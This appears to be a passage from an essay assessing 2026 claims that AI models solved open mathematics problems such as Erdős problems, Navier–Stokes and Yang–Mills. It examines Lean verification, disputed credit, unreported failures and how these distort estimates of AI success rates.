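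For the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty referees graded 39 proofs without knowing who had written them, and at least one proof received a passing grade for seven of the ten problems. The second round is much better evidence than the first, because the organisers also reported the failures. But somebody had already found a short proof for each problem. An open problem may have no short proof, or none that uses known methods.

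AI models then solved some famous problems. The conjecture that OpenAI's model disproved in May 2026 was about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had studied the question for nearly 80 years (OpenAI, 2026). Bloom, who had criticised people for treating his website as a benchmark, calls the solutions to this problem and two others a watershed, because many mathematicians had written papers on those problems.

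In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by a pre-release version of Astra, which it described as a selection. All came with Lean proofs, and according to Willison (2026), OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. He adds that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The success rate would be 100% if there were none, but 1% if there were 990, which would bring the cost to $200,000 per solution.

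One of the ten results was a proof that a non-sofic group exists, a kind of algebraic structure that finite permutations can't approximate. Scientific American reports that two recent papers, which OpenAI's announcement didn't mention, had made important progress towards it. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, adds that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable then proved the same result in their ordinary chat interfaces. Perhaps these models could have solved the problem earlier if someone had asked. Knowing that a problem has a solution also helps a lot, because it tells people which problem is worth another try.

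### Navier–Stokes and ten thousand agents

In September OpenAI claimed a much bigger result, on one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. The problem asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is one of the versions the official problem accepts.

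OpenAI used a new internal model that it describes as significantly more capable than Astra. It launched groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones, and told some groups to look for a proof and others for a disproof. About 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, about a fluid without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They later used an AI tool to collect each group's most useful ideas and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the start. Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean.

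On this account, the staff acted more like managers than co-authors, since the mathematical ideas they passed on came from the agents. But the staff chose the problem, and their choice drew on outside information. OpenAI began work after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had in fact solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity.

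Buckmaster and Alpöge accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas. OpenAI denied this but couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The general approach already existed, and Scientific American traces it to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who said they were a little in shock at the result.

Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that the pair also alleged OpenAI had spent about $15 million on computing power, which would be 50,000 times the budget for one Erdős problem. The two results therefore can't belong on the same success curve unless the curve accounts for the difference in spending.

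### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A few were exceptions, including a result on the Riemann zeta function.

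International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, which allows a rough estimate of its success rate. Dividing the 372 families of results by 4,000 gives about 9%. The true rate could be well above or below that, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, a family can cover more than one problem, and some of the results are partial or may be wrong.

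Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but they are only the ones OpenAI noticed first.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, more than 200 have no machine check. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data.

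The table gives the state of the main claims at the end of November 2026.

| Claim | Machine check | Check by mathematicians or physicists |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's five Erdős solutions | all five passed | Bloom has written informal explanations, but full papers are still to come |
| Navier–Stokes | passed | a team found that the paper and the Lean proof don't match |
| 722 manuscripts | about 42% of main results | patchy; three withdrawn, at least 14 revised |
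| Yang–Mills theory | passed, for a weaker statement than OpenAI announced | partial assessment by a committee of five physicists |

Many of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age that a senior colleague couldn't make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it if he were a journal editor. Others were more impressed. The Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas, quoted in Infobae, sees the release as the start of a new era and ranks it above the Navier–Stokes proof.

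OpenAI's October release also included solutions to problems on Bloom's list. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that by 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from any source, many of them from that release. The share solved rose from 7%, counting all of Astra's attempts, to 25% in about two months.

Going from 5 to 17 solved problems out of 68 needn't have taken a leap in general ability. It is a gain of about 1.4 units in log-odds, which on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI corresponds to about 7 ECI points, or half a year of progress at the recent rate. The comparison is crude, because the 17 include solutions by anyone and nobody outside OpenAI knows what its attempts on these problems cost. The new model also has no public ECI score, so forecasters can't check whether its general ability rose by about that much.

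### What a machine check settles

Lean determines whether a proof follows from the rules of logic and its stated assumptions. To guard against cheating, Epoch AI's set-up also uses a separate program to check that the model has proved exactly the given statement, without changing any of its definitions or adding an assumption.

But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about the ten results in August, none of which had been peer reviewed at the time. The translation into Lean can fail in two ways, and both have happened with OpenAI's results.

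Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. The study, by a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen still thinks that the Lean code contains a real solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the proof that mathematicians have been reading in the paper is not the one that was checked by computer.

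The claimed Yang–Mills proof established less than the prize problem requires. Yang–Mills theory underlies modern particle physics, and putting it on a rigorous mathematical footing is another Millennium problem. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists, but left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of physicists, who didn't publish it at first. After the committee released the Lean code, the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* pointed out that the code proves only "weak existence". Roughly, this means that approximate versions of the theory have some limit, but not necessarily one with the right properties. The official description of the prize problem excludes this kind of proof unless it comes with further results.

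The post is hostile to OpenAI throughout, but its main objection is based on the text of the official problem, and the Lean check does not address it. A follow-up, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, notes that the committee has since released the full manuscript. It calls the assessments of the parts that go beyond pure Yang–Mills theory highly incomplete.

Two other results from 26 October also need more checking. OpenAI claims to have proved the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns the space needed to turn an infinitely thin needle. It also claims to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. It published the model's output for both, so experts can examine it.

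### Why the record is hard to read

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, argued in a 2026 lecture that most of this evidence doesn't come from controlled conditions. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, he complained that companies announce successes but not failures, rarely disclose the cost or the number of attempts, and don't show how much people helped. It is also often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

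Unpublished failures matter most for estimating how a success rate depends on ability. Suppose a company tries 100 problems with one model and gets two solutions, then tries 4,000 with a slightly better model and gets 120. The success rate has risen from 2% to 3%, but someone who sees only the announcements will think the new model is 60 times as good. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

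Even that list might not be enough. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with some of the questions in the manuscripts, because they doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of such specific ones. A model that chooses its own questions can favour those it is likely to answer, so its success rate would depend on which questions it chose as well as on its ability.

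People also select problems that look solvable, so the results are a poor sample of open problems. OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes because the related problem had been solved. Those other problems are still open, but the agents worked on them so briefly that this is little evidence that the model can't solve them.

Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were neglected rather than hard. Bloom writes that mathematicians had forgotten them until his website drew attention to them again, and that the solutions were straightforward adaptations of well-known techniques. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another set of open problems, which mathematicians have graded by significance for much the same reason.

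Bloom's list of 68 avoids most of these distortions, but it has an opposite one: it makes new models look weaker than they are, because it leaves out problems that earlier models solved. He chose among problems that were still open in August 2026, after people had been trying AI on the website's problems for well over a year. He estimates that AI had already solved three to five others of the same calibre. Including those would bring AI's total to between 5 out of 71 and 7 out of 73, or about 7% to 10%, though the earlier solutions had no common budget.

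Having to write proofs in Lean also lowers the score by an unknown amount. Astra may have found correct arguments for some of the other 66 problems, but the money ran out before it could formalise them.

### Outside mathematics

Other sciences have no proof checker like Lean, so it is even harder to say what an AI model discovered. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, much of the discovery came before Claude's contribution. A proof checker couldn't settle this dispute, which is about who knew what and when.

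Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that these agents were better at carrying out research than at producing results that experts would accept.

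The mathematics results may therefore overstate how close AI is to doing research as a whole, because somebody has usually supplied a precise question. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. METR's staff saw a similar weakness in the evaluations that models designed for them. The October manuscripts could be a counterexample if the model did invent some of the questions, but mathematicians would first have to decide whether those questions were worth asking.
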